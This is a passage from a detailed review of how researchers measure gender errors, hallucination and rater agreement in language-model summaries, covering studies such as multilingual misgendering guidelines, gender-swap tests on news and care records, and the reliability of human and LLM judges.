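The models also inferred gender from relationships. One text says that Eli Thompson cooked dinner for "the husband", and GPT-4o wrote "her husband", apparently inferring from the husband that Thompson was a woman. Kotek and colleagues left such cases out of their main rates when they did not concern the gender of the text's main person. The excluded cases and other side errors, such as the plural Jacksons, made up 2.2% of the data. In a summary of a meeting or a medical visit, the evaluator has to check the gender given for everyone mentioned, including a spouse who never speaks.

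### When verbs and nouns carry gender

English marks gender mostly in pronouns and a few nouns, but many languages mark it in far more places. In Russian, a past-tense verb agrees with its subject, so "Dr Lee asked" is *sprosil* for a man and *sprosila* for a woman. An English summary can avoid assuming a gender by repeating Dr Lee's name, but a Russian one would still have to choose a verb ending or rearrange the sentence.

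The source language may also mark gender where English doesn't. A Russian patient who says "I fell" uses the masculine *upal* or the feminine *upala*, a distinction that is lost in English. An evaluator therefore can't score gender from an English translation of the transcript.

Some languages also use masculine forms for people in general. In Spanish, a group of ten women and one man takes the masculine plural. In a survey by Sitaram and colleagues, native speakers described masculine plurals as a common neutral choice, while speakers of Greek and Ukrainian reported a growing preference for other constructions. Whether a masculine plural counts as an assumed gender therefore depends on the language, and raters need instructions on it. Turkish makes no gender distinctions, so a summary can reveal an assumed gender only through a word such as "woman" or an explicit statement.

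### A test of guidelines in 27 languages

Sitaram and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, wrote guidelines for 42 languages and dialects and tested whether adding them to a prompt reduces gender errors in meeting summaries. They started from Microsoft's style guides for inclusive writing and asked ten native speakers of each language how far they agreed with the advice. Agreement averaged 4.2 out of 5, but only 3.7 for German as used in Germany, where speakers disagreed about an asterisk that makes nouns gender-neutral, as in *Kolleg\*innen* (colleagues). Under the revised guideline, the model should use the asterisk only if the user has already used it, and should use a real person's preferred pronouns.

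The researchers could afford human evaluation in 27 of the languages. They wrote 20 meeting scenarios, such as a man, a woman and a person of unclear gender discussing a new brand of soap. They used GPT-4o to turn each scenario into a transcript in every language, then prompted it again to check that the participants' genders matched the scenario. Native speakers then corrected the transcripts. The researchers therefore knew each participant's gender, or knew that it was unclear.

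GPT-4o summarised each transcript twice, once with the guidelines for its language and once without. Three native speakers per language checked each summary for both kinds of gender error and rated its quality from 0 to 2.

| Measure | Without guidelines | With guidelines | Languages that improved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries with a gender assumption | 70% | 24% | 96% |
| Summaries with a gender mistake | 26% | 14% | 54% |
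| Average quality (0 to 2) | 1.7 | 1.8 | 65% |

With the guidelines, gender assumptions fell substantially in nearly every language. The result for mistakes is weaker than the abstract's claim that the guidelines are "very effective in reducing misgendering rates across all languages". That claim is true of the average, but mistakes fell in only about half of the languages. They rose slightly in Spanish, Hungarian, Dutch and Ukrainian, and sharply in Russian.

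The paper doesn't explain the rise in Russian. Advice to use general nouns may backfire there because many of those nouns are masculine. For example, a summary that calls a woman "the participant" could use a masculine noun and verb for her.

The figures for single languages are also very uncertain. Each condition had 20 summaries per language, so one summary changes the rate by five percentage points. On average, the number of summaries with mistakes fell from about five in 20 to about three, so a language's count could easily move up or down by one through luck. A small change in one language, such as a rise in Spanish, is therefore weak evidence that the guidelines help or do harm there.

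The 70% should be treated with more caution than the fall, because it is a poor estimate of how often ordinary summaries assume a gender. The researchers' prompt for writing summaries, with or without guidelines, included the instruction "Name and specify the gender of all participants first." Some scenarios deliberately included a person whose gender couldn't be identified from the transcript, so the model had to guess or admit that it didn't know. A meeting assistant without this instruction could use the person's name instead.

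The instruction may also explain how gender mistakes could arise in Hungarian, which has no separate words for "he" and "she". A summary that begins by listing participants and their genders can get them wrong in any language. The comparison between the two conditions is still fair, because both had the instruction. But there may have been more mistakes for guidelines against assumptions to correct than there would be in a product that never asks for genders.

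### Agreement among raters, and with a judge

The native speakers agreed well with one another. Their average kappa was 0.75, with 0.82 for assumptions and 0.63 for quality. If that average is the mean of the kappas for assumptions, quality and mistakes, kappa for mistakes was about 0.80.

Sitaram and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the summaries. Its kappa with the humans' majority vote was 0.42 for assumptions, 0.14 for mistakes and 0.03 for quality. The humans agreed closely with each other on mistakes, so vague labels are unlikely to explain GPT-4o's low agreement with them there.

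A kappa of 0.14 is low. Suppose the humans and the judge each flag 20% of the summaries, the average of the two human rates for mistakes. Chance agreement would then be 0.2² + 0.8², or 68%, and their actual agreement would be 72.5%. Only about 31% of the judge's flags would match a human one, compared with 20% if the judge flagged summaries at random.

The wording of the judge's prompt may explain part of the disagreement. The raters' definition of a mistake includes calling a non-binary person "he", and some of the participants were non-binary or genderfluid. The judge's prompt defines a mistake as a mismatch when the transcript provides "a specific gender (male/female)". A judge that followed this literally would not count "he" for a non-binary person as a mistake. With earlier versions of the prompt, the judge had also counted assumptions as mistakes, so the researchers repeated the distinction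 between the two several times in the prompt.

The judge was also wrong about the effect of the guidelines. With the guidelines, it reported fewer mistakes in Spanish, Hungarian, Russian and Ukrainian, where humans found more. When the researchers showed it both versions of a summary and asked which handled gender better, it chose the version with guidelines more often in every language. That comparison is weak evidence about mistakes, because the task in the published prompt is to pick the summary that makes no gender *assumption*.

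The judge, GPT-4o, dates from 2024 and had also written the transcripts and summaries. A newer judge with a better definition could do much better. But a team using only this judge would have concluded that the guidelines reduced mistakes in Russian, when the native speakers found a large increase.

### Why the first pronoun is not enough

Other automatic tests measure whether a language model keeps using the pronouns it has been given. *Agree to Disagree* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of these tests. The models mostly continued a sentence or two about one person, and none of them wrote summaries.

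A probability-based test gives the model a text with a gap, such as "Robin's pronouns are she/her. Robin was early, so ___ waited outside." The test fills the gap with each possible pronoun and checks which version the model assigns the highest probability. FacEval tests for swapped speakers in a similar way. A generation-based test has the model continue the text and checks which pronoun it uses.

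The researchers adapted three existing datasets so that they could run both tests on each item. They used six open-weight models and four pronouns: "he", "she", "they" and "xe", a newer gender-neutral pronoun. The two tests gave conflicting results for 20.2% of the items, and for 24.2% of those with "xe".

On one dataset, the correlation between the two tests' verdicts was close to zero for nearly every model and pronoun, so failing one test on an item barely predicted failing the other. On another dataset, the correlation ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The researchers had made that dataset's gapped sentences from the models' own continuations, so the two tests used more similar text. A model's preference between prepared sentences is therefore weak evidence of how often it will write a wrong pronoun itself.

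Some of the conflict may come from the way the generation-based test is scored. To avoid linking every pronoun to a person, the program takes the first pronoun in the output and assumes that it refers to the main person. This shortcut can fail in both directions. Here are two examples with Robin as the main person:

| Output | Verdict from the first pronoun | What is actually wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
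| Robin said she had knee pain. He takes ibuprofen most evenings. | Correct | "He" is a mistake about Robin |
| Dr Lee said he would see Robin again. | Mistake about Robin | "He" is an assumption about Dr Lee |

Subramonian and colleagues found both failures when two of them read 2,400 outputs. In a sample they both marked, the two agreed on 96% of the pronoun labels. For many of the models, the automatic verdicts matched the human ones less than 96% of the time.

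In their reading, the researchers also found misgendering that a pronoun count would miss. After a prompt stating that Elizabeth's pronouns are "he/him/his", some models still called Elizabeth a girl. The researchers caution that whether a word like "girl" misgenders a real person depends on that person and the context. Models also often avoided pronouns by repeating the name or occupation, particularly when the pronoun was "xe". The automatic test counts this as a success, although avoiding a pronoun doesn't show that the model can use it.

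The readers noticed, but did not count, a tendency to give everyone in a text the same pronouns. For example, if the doctor was "she", the patient was also "she". In a summary, that would mean assuming the second person's gender. The first-pronoun shortcut is even less suitable for meetings, because a summary may mention six people and the first pronoun refers to only one of them.

Subramonian and colleagues recommend testing the kind of output that people will use, and counting gendered words beyond pronouns. For summaries, that means checking every gendered word in a complete summary. The score still covers only the words for a person's gender, so a summary with correct pronouns could describe women and men differently.

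### "They" for everyone, or a guess

When a meeting assistant has no pronouns on record for a participant, its developer can make it write "they" or let it guess. Complaints on the user forum of Zoom, the video-call company, show that both choices cause problems. The posts can't be used to estimate an error rate, because they come from people with a reason to complain and nobody counted the summaries that were right.

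In *Pronouns in Zoom AI Companion Meeting Summary*, sandrineg (2023) asked Zoom in November to use the pronouns in people's profiles or else "they". In December, a Zoom employee announced that summaries now did so. Several users objected. One found the summaries hard to follow because "they" can mean one person or several. Another was replacing the pronouns by hand before sending summaries to clients.

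One objector argued that a name is enough to identify the gender of 99.9% of people. If that were right, and errors were independent, guessing from names would misgender someone in about 1% of ten-person meetings. At 95% accuracy, it would misgender someone in about 40% of them. The objector gave no evidence for the 99.9% figure, and accuracy would vary between groups of names.

In *AI Companion is misgendering me*, leighc (2024) wrote that summaries regularly called him "she", although his profile listed "he/him" and he always shared his pronouns. The software may have guessed from his first name, Leigh, but that can't be confirmed from a forum post. Another user, Reckstarr (2025), described a summary that added "-le" to the end of a man's name and then called him "she" in *AI Companion has the wrong gender for someone in the meeting*.

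Zoom's staff gave different accounts of how the feature works. Besides the first thread, the relevant replies are to ivy1 (2024), in *AI companion misgendering attendees*, and to CharlieW (2025), in *Pronouns still incorrect*:

| Date of reply | If the user has saved pronouns | If the user has not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2023 | Summaries use them | Summaries use "they" |
| June 2024 | Summaries should use them | The language model chooses |
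| May 2025 (support message quoted by a user) | Not stated | The language model chooses |
| December 2025 | Summaries do not automatically use them | Not stated |

Current documentation doesn't settle whether Zoom's meeting summaries use saved pronouns. Zoom's description of its AI features says the company makes the summaries from speech-to-text data, but the passage on summaries doesn't mention pronouns. Guides from two universities, The New School's *How to Use Meeting Summary with AI Companion* and EPFL's *Meeting Summary with Zoom AI*, warn that the language model will assign pronouns to users who don't set and share their own. Stanford University tells its users that the feature applies saved pronouns, which conflicts with the employee's reply of December 2025. In January and February 2026, users in the forum threads were still reporting wrong pronouns despite having saved their own.

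Seattle University's *Zoom AI Companion* reports that the software misgendered people during a pilot, and that it infers gender from first names when people have no saved pronouns. The page gives no count of these errors.

An evaluator with only the transcripts could not tell whether saved pronouns work, because "she" for Leigh would count as an assumption if nobody had mentioned his gender. The evaluator would also need the profiles and a suitable group of participants. The user ivy1 suggested trying to reproduce the problem with someone who has a traditionally masculine name and uses feminine or non-binary pronouns. Such participants are the most informative, because software that ignored every profile and chose pronouns based on names would still use the right ones for most other people.

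## Do summaries invent different things about women and men?

A program might get every pronoun right but still name a man's illness while only hinting at a woman's, or invent a detail about a woman that it would not invent about a man. Researchers can't detect this by checking summaries one at a time, so they compare them in pairs.

### The gender-swap test

In the test, researchers copy a source and change only the names, pronouns, titles and other gendered words, so that a woman becomes a man or the reverse. The same program then summarises both versions. If the summaries differ by more than chance over many such pairs, the gendered words must be the cause.

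Comparing ordinary summaries of women and men is much less reliable, because the sources differ too. Steen and Markert (2024), in *Bias in News Summarization*, found that news articles with more male words also had more words about sport, while those with more female words had more about family. To show how this misleads, they wrote simple summarisers. One picked three sentences at random from each article, so its choices could not be biased towards either gender. Another was deliberately sexist, and picked the sentences with the most male words from sports articles and the most female words from family articles. They scored both with a commonly used measure, which is how far the mix of male and female words in the summaries is from an even split. On one collection of articles, the random program got a bias score of 0.15 and the sexist one 0.02.

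### What can spoil a swap

Some facts become unusual or impossible when the speaker's gender is changed. If Robin becomes a man, "I'm the only woman on my roofing crew" turns into "I'm the only man on my roofing crew", which implies a crew of women and is unusual enough to affect a summary by itself. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a test of how language models rank emergency patients by urgency, left out pregnancy and complaints such as ovarian or prostate problems for this reason. The exclusions are sensible, but because of them the test can't measure how models handle the conditions most closely tied to sex.

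A new first name may suggest a different race or age as well as a different gender. *EQUITRIAGE* therefore included some versions that changed only the gender, so that a woman called Keisha became a man called Keisha, and others that changed only the name.

The program that makes the swap can introduce errors. *Matriarchy Classics* (2026), a project that reverses gender in old novels, found that language models changed characters' names inconsistently and missed some gendered words for clothing. One safeguard is to check each altered text against the original. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) did this for transcripts of customer calls, using a language model to compare the versions and discarding those whose meaning had changed. Recordings are harder to swap than transcripts because, as *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*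 (2026) points out, converting a voice changes more than its apparent gender.

A language model can write two different summaries of the same text. Researchers need enough pairs to separate the effect of gender from this variation, and ideally they also measure the variation itself.

### Invented people in news summaries

Steen and Markert made 20 versions of each of 683 news articles by changing people's first names, pronouns and titles. In one set, half the people in each article were women and half were men. In the other, everyone in an article had the same gender. They tested seven summarisers, all now out of date: two versions each of BART and Pegasus, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2.

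They defined three kinds of bias:

| Bias | Definition | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inclusion | A person's gender affects whether the summary mentions them | The odds of a mention for one gender divided by the odds for the other, minus 1 |
| Hallucination | Invented people tend to have one gender | The distance between the share of men among them and 50% |
| Representation | Summaries differ in any way with the gender of the people in the source | How well a program can tell which version a summary came from |

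Inclusion bias was close to zero, at 0.00 to 0.04. A score of 0.04 means that if the summaries mention 50% of the people of one gender, they mention 51% of the other. To check that the measure could detect bias, the researchers told one model to focus on women, and its score rose to 0.71.

To score hallucination bias, the researchers had to assign a gender to people named in a summary but not in the article. Their program looked for a Wikipedia page whose title exactly matched the invented name and counted the gendered pronouns on it. If there was no such page, it used US census data on names. Names it could not classify, such as "Obama" without a first name, did not count towards the score.

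In summaries from the version of BART trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles, the program found 238 invented men and 29 invented women. Men were 89% of the total, which gives a score of 0.39 out of a possible 0.5. Scores across the seven models ranged from 0.31 to 0.44, so between 81% and 94% of the invented people were men.

Many of these were public figures from the time of the articles, such as Mikhail Gorbachev. Sometimes a model restored the name the researchers had replaced. BART and Pegasus also credited articles to CNN or BBC contributors who had not written them, which is role misattribution as well as hallucination. The excess of men probably reflects who appeared in the news and who wrote it. It does not show that a model invents more when the source is about a man.

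They also found a more direct example of a summary inventing something about a woman but not a man. One article reports that a commodities exchange has named someone called Levin vice president and chief economist. When the article said "Roger Levin", the version of BART trained on BBC articles wrote that the exchange had appointed a new chief economist. When it said "Melissa Levin", the summary said that the exchange had appointed "its first female executive", though nothing in the article supports "first".

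That model's summaries contained "first woman" or "first female" 23 times, "first man" once and "first male" never. The researchers found no similar pattern in the other six models. Even for this model, 23 is small compared with the roughly 6,800 articles in which everyone was a woman. About ten of those articles were versions of the same original, so a few originals could account for most of the cases.

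Steen and Markert concluded that gender had little effect on which people the summaries mentioned, and that gender bias, where it occurred, was often linked to hallucination. They suggest that making summaries more faithful would therefore also reduce bias.

### The same test on later models

Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, ran Steen and Markert's test on eight newer models, which others have since overtaken. These are the results for six of them. The last column converts the hallucination score into the share of invented people who had the more common gender:

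| Model | Inclusion score | Hallucination score | Share with the more common gender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.048 | 0.500 | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.010 | 0.450 | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.056 | 0.375 | 88% |
| o4-mini | 0.088 | 0.314 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.020 | 0.289 | 79% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.007 | 0.259 | 76% |

The score depends only on the gender mix of the people a model invents, not on how many it invents. It therefore can't support Mekky and colleagues' reading of Claude's 0.500 as a sign of poor factual reliability. A model that invented one man in thousands of summaries would score 0.500, while a model that invented 760 men and 240 women would score 0.260. The paper gives no counts, so readers can't tell which model invented the most people. The score also becomes less stable as models improve, because it is calculated from fewer invented people.

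The inclusion scores are still low, but GPT-4.1 did less well on a second measure of inclusion, which compares the mix of male and female words in the summaries with the mix in the articles. GPT-4.1 scored 0.126, a shift of almost 13 percentage points, while none of Steen and Markert's models scored above 0.07.

### Care records of 617 older people

Summaries of care records might affect what care people receive, which news summaries rarely do. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used social workers' descriptions of the needs of 617 older people in London, 361 of them women. Each description was 200 to 500 words long, and Rickman excluded any that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific details such as a mastectomy.

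Llama 3 made the swapped copies. To catch unwanted changes, Rickman kept only pairs that had the same number of sentences and the same number of words in each sentence, not counting gendered words. A pair could still pass if Llama 3 had replaced one non-gendered word with another.

Four models then summarised both versions: Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024, and the older BART and T5. Each did so at six maximum lengths, which gave 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. Rickman compared them in three ways:

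- **Sentiment.** Programs scored how positive each sentence was. Rickman first tried three such programs on the source texts and dropped one because it scored the male and female versions differently. Using it would have built a gender bias into the measurement.
- **Themes.** Rickman counted words from four lists, which covered physical health, mental health, physical appearance and subjective terms such as "rude".
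- **Single words.** Rickman tested whether each word appeared more often for one gender, with a correction for the large number of words tested.

Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any of these. Gemma differed on all three. Its summaries of men were more negative, and the word counts suggest why:

| Words in Gemma's summaries | Female versions | Male versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
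| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

"Text" is on the list because Gemma often began a woman's summary by writing that the text described her needs, but stated a man's needs directly. The overall gap in health terms is modest, at about 5% for physical health and 8% for mental health, but some pairs of summaries differed widely. In one pair, the man's summary described a hospital stay after a fall and treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned the fall and "subsequent health complications". In another, the man was described as having a complex medical history and poor mobility, and the woman as independent "despite her limitations".

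A diagnosis that appears only in the man's summary could be missing from the woman's or invented for the man. Rickman therefore searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and checked each against its source. Across all four models, only 18 were inventions, 11 about women and 7 about men. Gemma's summaries left out women's conditions rather than inventing conditions for men. The search covered only medical terms, so it does not rule out other inventions, such as a false statement about someone's mood.

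Faulty swaps are an unlikely explanation for Gemma's results. All four models summarised the same pairs, and a difference between the versions large enough to affect Gemma's summaries should have affected Llama 3's too. Rickman also found similar patterns in about 400 invented case notes, again for Gemma and not for Llama 3. Rickman cites other work that found more gender bias when Llama 3 summarised content from Wikipedia, so these results don't show that Llama 3 is free of gender bias in general.

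### Faithful sentences, unequal summaries

An error count can miss a difference like Gemma's completely. Suppose a program summarises Robin's visit twice, once with Robin as a man and once as a woman:

| Version | Summary |
| --- | --- |
| Man | Robin has had knee pain for two weeks and takes ibuprofen most evenings. |
| Woman | Robin described a knee problem and is taking medication for it. |

The visit supports both sentences, and neither credits anything to the wrong person or contains a gendered word. An annotator looking for hallucination, misattribution or wrong gender would therefore find no errors, even though a reader would learn more about the man's knee.

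Some measures might even favour the woman's summary. A vague statement is easier to support than a specific one, so an entailment metric could give it the higher score. If a program were consistently vaguer about women, its summaries of women could have a lower hallucination rate.

Counting omissions helps only if the evaluator compares the two versions. Every summary leaves something out, so the missing "two weeks" looks like an ordinary choice until the evaluator sees that the man's summary includes it. An annotator would mark the invented "first female executive" as a hallucination, but would need the version with Roger Levin to suspect that a woman's name prompted it. Evaluators can use almost any error measure this way by applying it to both versions in many swapped pairs and comparing the totals.

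Rickman argues that vaguer summaries could lead to less care for women, because councils allocate care by need. The study did not test any care decisions. Rickman told The Guardian that nobody knew which models councils were using (*AI tools used by English councils downplay women's health issues, study finds*, 2025). Google replied that the study had tested the first generation of Gemma, when a third was already available.

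*Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) states people's gender in the prompt instead of swapping it. Three small open-weight models summarised 154 interviews in which Americans told their life stories, and listed each person's core values. The models then repeated both tasks with an added sentence in the prompt saying whether the person was a Black man, Black woman, white man or white woman.

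With that label, Llama 3.1 8B listed "hard work" more often for white men and less often for white women than it did without the label. The stories were otherwise the same, so the label caused any real change. But the label gave race and gender together, and the stories often revealed a person's gender anyway, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of gender as swapping it would. The researchers also tested about 20 values for each of four groups, and a few of those differences would pass a significance test by chance.

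Psychology researchers found gender stereotypes more often in the summaries of men than in those of women. They reported stereotypes in 25% to 33% of their ratings for men, depending on the model, compared with 8% to 12% for women. This comparison covers only eight interviews, four with men and four with women, which the researchers read in full.

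## What do human raters notice, and how far do they agree?

Researchers test automatic metrics and LLM judges against human labels. The reliability of those tests depends on which errors the raters overlook and how often they agree with each other.

### An early study of all three errors

Manuvinakurike and colleagues at Intel studied how well language models small enough to run on a personal computer could summarise conversations. They asked raters about hallucination, wrong roles and wrong gender in the summaries. Most of the models had about 11 billion parameters or fewer, and they added the much larger GPT-3.5 Turbo for comparison. The conversations came from two public collections of short everyday dialogues.

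The raters were volunteer employees with graduate degrees who knew what the task was about, and each rated as many summaries as they could. On one web page they saw a conversation with two summaries in random order, one by a model and one human-written reference. They compared the two overall and on qualities such as informativeness and conciseness. Another page showed only the model's summary, with the three yes-or-no questions. The researchers then correlated the answers for 286 randomly chosen summaries with the quality ratings:

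| Error | Quality rating | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination | Factual | −0.77 |
| Hallucination | Overall | −0.71 |
| Wrong speaker | Not specified | −0.31 |
| Wrong gender | Overall | −0.18 |

The paper doesn't report how many of the 286 summaries had each error, or how often raters agreed. Studies of dialogue summarisation frequently leave out any measure of agreement, according to the review *CADS* (2024). Manuvinakurike and colleagues caution that their sample was too small for a firm conclusion.

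With the best prompt for each model, the raters preferred summaries by models trained to follow instructions over the human references, even though they rated the references as more factually consistent.

The correlation for hallucination is strong partly because of what the question asked. Raters had to say whether a summary contained "irrelevant phrases not related to the input", and some of these small models wrote text that had nothing to do with the conversation. In one randomly chosen example, a patient tells a doctor about trouble breathing. One model's summary moved on to the International Monetary Fund and an internship at the US embassy in Beijing, and another model wrote a list of exam questions. Raters can hardly miss errors like these, but the invented fall in Robin's summary is much easier to miss. A rater who took the question literally might also accept the fall, because it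 is relevant to a sore knee.

The conversation in the same example never gives the patient's gender, but three of the 18 summaries call the patient "she" and two call the patient "he". It is unclear whether raters would have reported these as errors. They had to judge whether the summary attributed genders properly, where that applied, but the paper's example of an error is "he instead of she", which is a wrong gender rather than an assumed one.

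### Did the raters forgive wrong gender?

The −0.18 may mean that raters were more forgiving of wrong gender, as the researchers thought, but that depends on how common the error was. The effect of the error's frequency on the figure can be calculated.

Suppose a share p of summaries has the error, and the error lowers a summary's rating by d standard deviations. The standard deviation here is the spread of ratings among summaries that all have the error, or all lack it. Let q = 1 − p, and score the error as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The covariance between the error and the rating is then −dpq. The standard deviation of the error is √(pq), and that of all the ratings together is √(1 + d²pq), because the error itself adds to their spread. Dividing the covariance by both gives the correlation:

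r = −d√(pq) / √(1 + d²pq)

Here are some values:

| Share of summaries with the error | Penalty of 0.5 | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | −0.24 | −0.45 | −0.71 |
| 20% | −0.20 | −0.37 | −0.62 |
| 5% | −0.11 | −0.21 | −0.40 |
| 1% | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.20 |

If an error lowers a summary's rating by one standard deviation, the correlation between error and rating is −0.45 when half the summaries have the error but only −0.21 when 5% do. A correlation of −0.18 could therefore come from a penalty of half a standard deviation if 16% of the summaries got someone's gender wrong, one standard deviation if 3.5% did, or two if 0.8% did.

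Rarity is still unlikely to explain the whole gap between wrong gender and hallucination. A correlation of −0.71 implies a penalty of at least two standard deviations, however common hallucination was. Raters could have penalised wrong gender as heavily only if it appeared in at most 0.8% of the summaries, or about two of the 286. That is possible, but surprising for models that guessed a patient's gender so freely, unless raters accepted nearly all such guesses.

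Faults other than hallucination may explain part of the penalty of two standard deviations. A model that starts writing about embassy internships probably writes a bad summary in other ways, and raters would have marked it down for those too.

The comparison between wrong gender and wrong speakers is much less clear. If 20% of the summaries had a wrong speaker, the correlation of −0.31 implies a penalty of about 0.8 standard deviations. Wrong gender would carry the same penalty if it appeared in about 5% of summaries, which is quite plausible. The correlations are also uncertain. With 286 independent ratings, their 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from −0.20 to −0.41 for wrong speakers and from −0.07 to −0.29 for wrong gender.

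Comparing summaries with a reference may have further weakened the correlation for gender. If both summaries make the same assumption, as the two about Ola did, it gives a rater no reason to prefer either, even if the rater dislikes such assumptions.

A more direct test would compare raters' scores for two copies of a summary that differ only in one pronoun. The result would not depend on how common the error is in ordinary summaries or on the rest of the summary. The same test would work for a swapped speaker.

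### Experts and crowd workers

The Intel raters all had a similar background, and other people might notice different things. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, had three experts and five crowd workers rate the same summaries of 100 news articles by 16 models. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, one of which was consistency with the article. One article reported that a guard at Buckingham Palace had slipped on a manhole cover. Here are the average consistency scores for three of its summaries:

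| Summary | Experts | Crowd workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate and readable | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| States that the incident "was caught on a manhole cover" | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Accurate but clumsy ("caught on camera camera camera") | 5.0 | 3.2 |

The crowd workers gave the false summary a higher score for consistency than the clumsy one. They may have let bad writing affect their judgement of the facts. Three summaries are too few to prove that, but the two groups' scores were also nearly uncorrelated across the whole collection.

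The crowd workers nevertheless agreed with one another slightly more than the experts did at first. Fabbri and colleagues reported a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for the crowd workers and 0.41 for the experts. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, but it also works with graded scores and more than two raters. High agreement doesn't show that the labels are right, because people who all judge a summary by how well it reads can agree closely and still miss a false statement.

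After the experts received further instructions and rated again, their alpha rose to 0.71. *HaRiM+* (2022), which proposes a metric for hallucination, cites this improvement as a reason to trust the experts' scores over the crowd workers'. The first-round figure also shows that expertise without detailed instructions was not enough for close agreement.

The kind of expertise raters have may also affect their judgements. Lango, Schmidtova and colleagues (2024) repeated an evaluation of how informative dialogue summaries were, using raters with different backgrounds. Education, field of study and native language made little difference, but a background in natural language processing, the field that studies summarisation, seemed to have the biggest effect. Asking about several qualities at once instead of one may also have changed the results, which could be a concern for any study in which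 the same people judge hallucination, speakers and gender together.

### Turning votes into a label

A benchmark usually needs one label per summary, so its makers need a rule for combining several raters' opinions. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) describes two such rules from TRUE, a benchmark that converts older datasets into yes-or-no labels.

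For SummEval, TRUE counts a summary as consistent only if all three experts gave it a 5. For QAGS, three annotators had answered yes or no on whether each sentence was consistent, and TRUE counts a summary as consistent only if every sentence got at least two yes votes.

To see how much the rule matters, suppose that each rater passes a sound summary 90% of the time and notices the error in a faulty one 60% of the time. If the raters judge whole summaries and their mistakes are independent, the results are:

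| Rule | Sound summaries that pass | Faulty summaries that fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One rater decides | 90% | 60% |
| Majority of three | 97% | 65% |
| All three must pass it | 73% | 94% |

If 10% of a set of summaries are faulty, the same raters will label 9% of the set as faulty under the majority rule and 34% under the unanimity rule.

TRUE's rule counts 18.4% of the SummEval summaries as hallucinated. Even if every summary were sound, the rule would produce that rate if each expert independently gave 4 or less to 6.5% of them. In practice, the experts probably marked down many of the same summaries, and some of those summaries contain real errors, as in the manhole cover example. But this calculation shows how sensitive the rate is to an occasional 4.

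The QAGS rule has a different weakness. Suppose three raters read Robin's summary and each notices a different error:

| Sentence | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Knee pain "since a fall" | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2. Works on a roofing crew | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 3. "He" for Robin | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 4. Dr Lee asked about a brace | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
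| 5. "She" for Dr Lee | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The summary counts as consistent because every sentence passes, even though all three raters found something wrong with it. A majority vote on the whole summary would have failed it by three votes to none.

The better rule depends on why the raters disagree. If two raters overlooked a swapped speaker and the third can point to the transcript line where Robin asks about the brace, the third is right and a majority vote will discard the correct answer. If they disagree about whether "probable strain from ladder work" is a fair inference, nobody has overlooked anything, and a majority vote is a reasonable way to settle it. For swapped speakers and wrong pronouns, it therefore makes sense to ask raters for evidence with each flag and have someone check it, instead of only counting votes.

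### An evaluation that gave different results

In *Challenges in Reproducing Human Evaluation Results for Role-Oriented Dialogue Summarization*, Ito, Fang and colleagues (2023) tested whether repeating the human evaluation from *Other Roles Matter!* (Lin and colleagues, 2022) would give similar results. A role-oriented summary covers one side of a conversation, such as the customer or the service agent. Lin and colleagues had proposed a method that takes the other side's words into account when summarising each role. They had added it to two existing models and concluded from human ratings that it improved the summaries.

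The repeat used 100 Chinese conversations. Four systems (the two models, each with and without the new method) wrote a customer summary and an agent summary of each conversation, for a total of 800 summaries. Three native Mandarin-speaking doctoral students scored each sentence 0, 1 or 2 for informativeness, lack of repetition and fluency. All three rated the same ten conversations to measure agreement, and then each rated 30 others alone.

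None of the three qualities is hallucination or role misattribution, so the study gives no error rate for either. It does show how fragile such ratings can be:

| Comparison with the original study | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Average kappa between raters | 0.48 in both studies |
| Correlation between the two studies' average scores | 0.89 to 0.90 |
| Comparisons of the new and old methods that went the same way | 56% to 75% |
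| Significant differences that appeared again | 1 of 4 |

The high correlation is less reassuring than it looks, because the 32 average scores it covers differed more between qualities than between methods. In the original study, fluency averaged 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1 and lack of repetition averaged 0.59. The repeat found similar averages, which alone raises the correlation. The new method's advantage averaged less than 0.02 in the original study and disappeared in the repeat. With one of the two models, the new method did no better than the old one on the overall score.

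Ito and colleagues ran into several problems:

- The paper did not describe the procedure in enough detail, so they had to ask Lin and colleagues for help.
- It did not explain which scores to use for the ten conversations that all three people rated. Ito and colleagues tried each rater's scores and then the average, which is why some results in the table are ranges.
- The raters filled in a spreadsheet, and the number of scores often didn't match the number of sentences. The researchers had to send the work back for correction.
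- Lin and colleagues had run many significance tests without correcting for their number, and had drawn conclusions from differences that were not significant. Over 16 comparisons, about one would pass the usual test by chance.

Where the original study found a significant difference, the repeat never found a significant one in the opposite direction. At most, the ratings support the conclusion that any benefit of the new method was too small for this evaluation to detect reliably.

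Ito and colleagues also considered the kappa of 0.48 low and suggested finding out why the raters disagreed before going on. If the raters had understood the instructions differently, better instructions might have solved the problem. If they had understood them and still disagreed, several people should have rated every conversation. Instead, 90 of the 100 conversations had only one rater.

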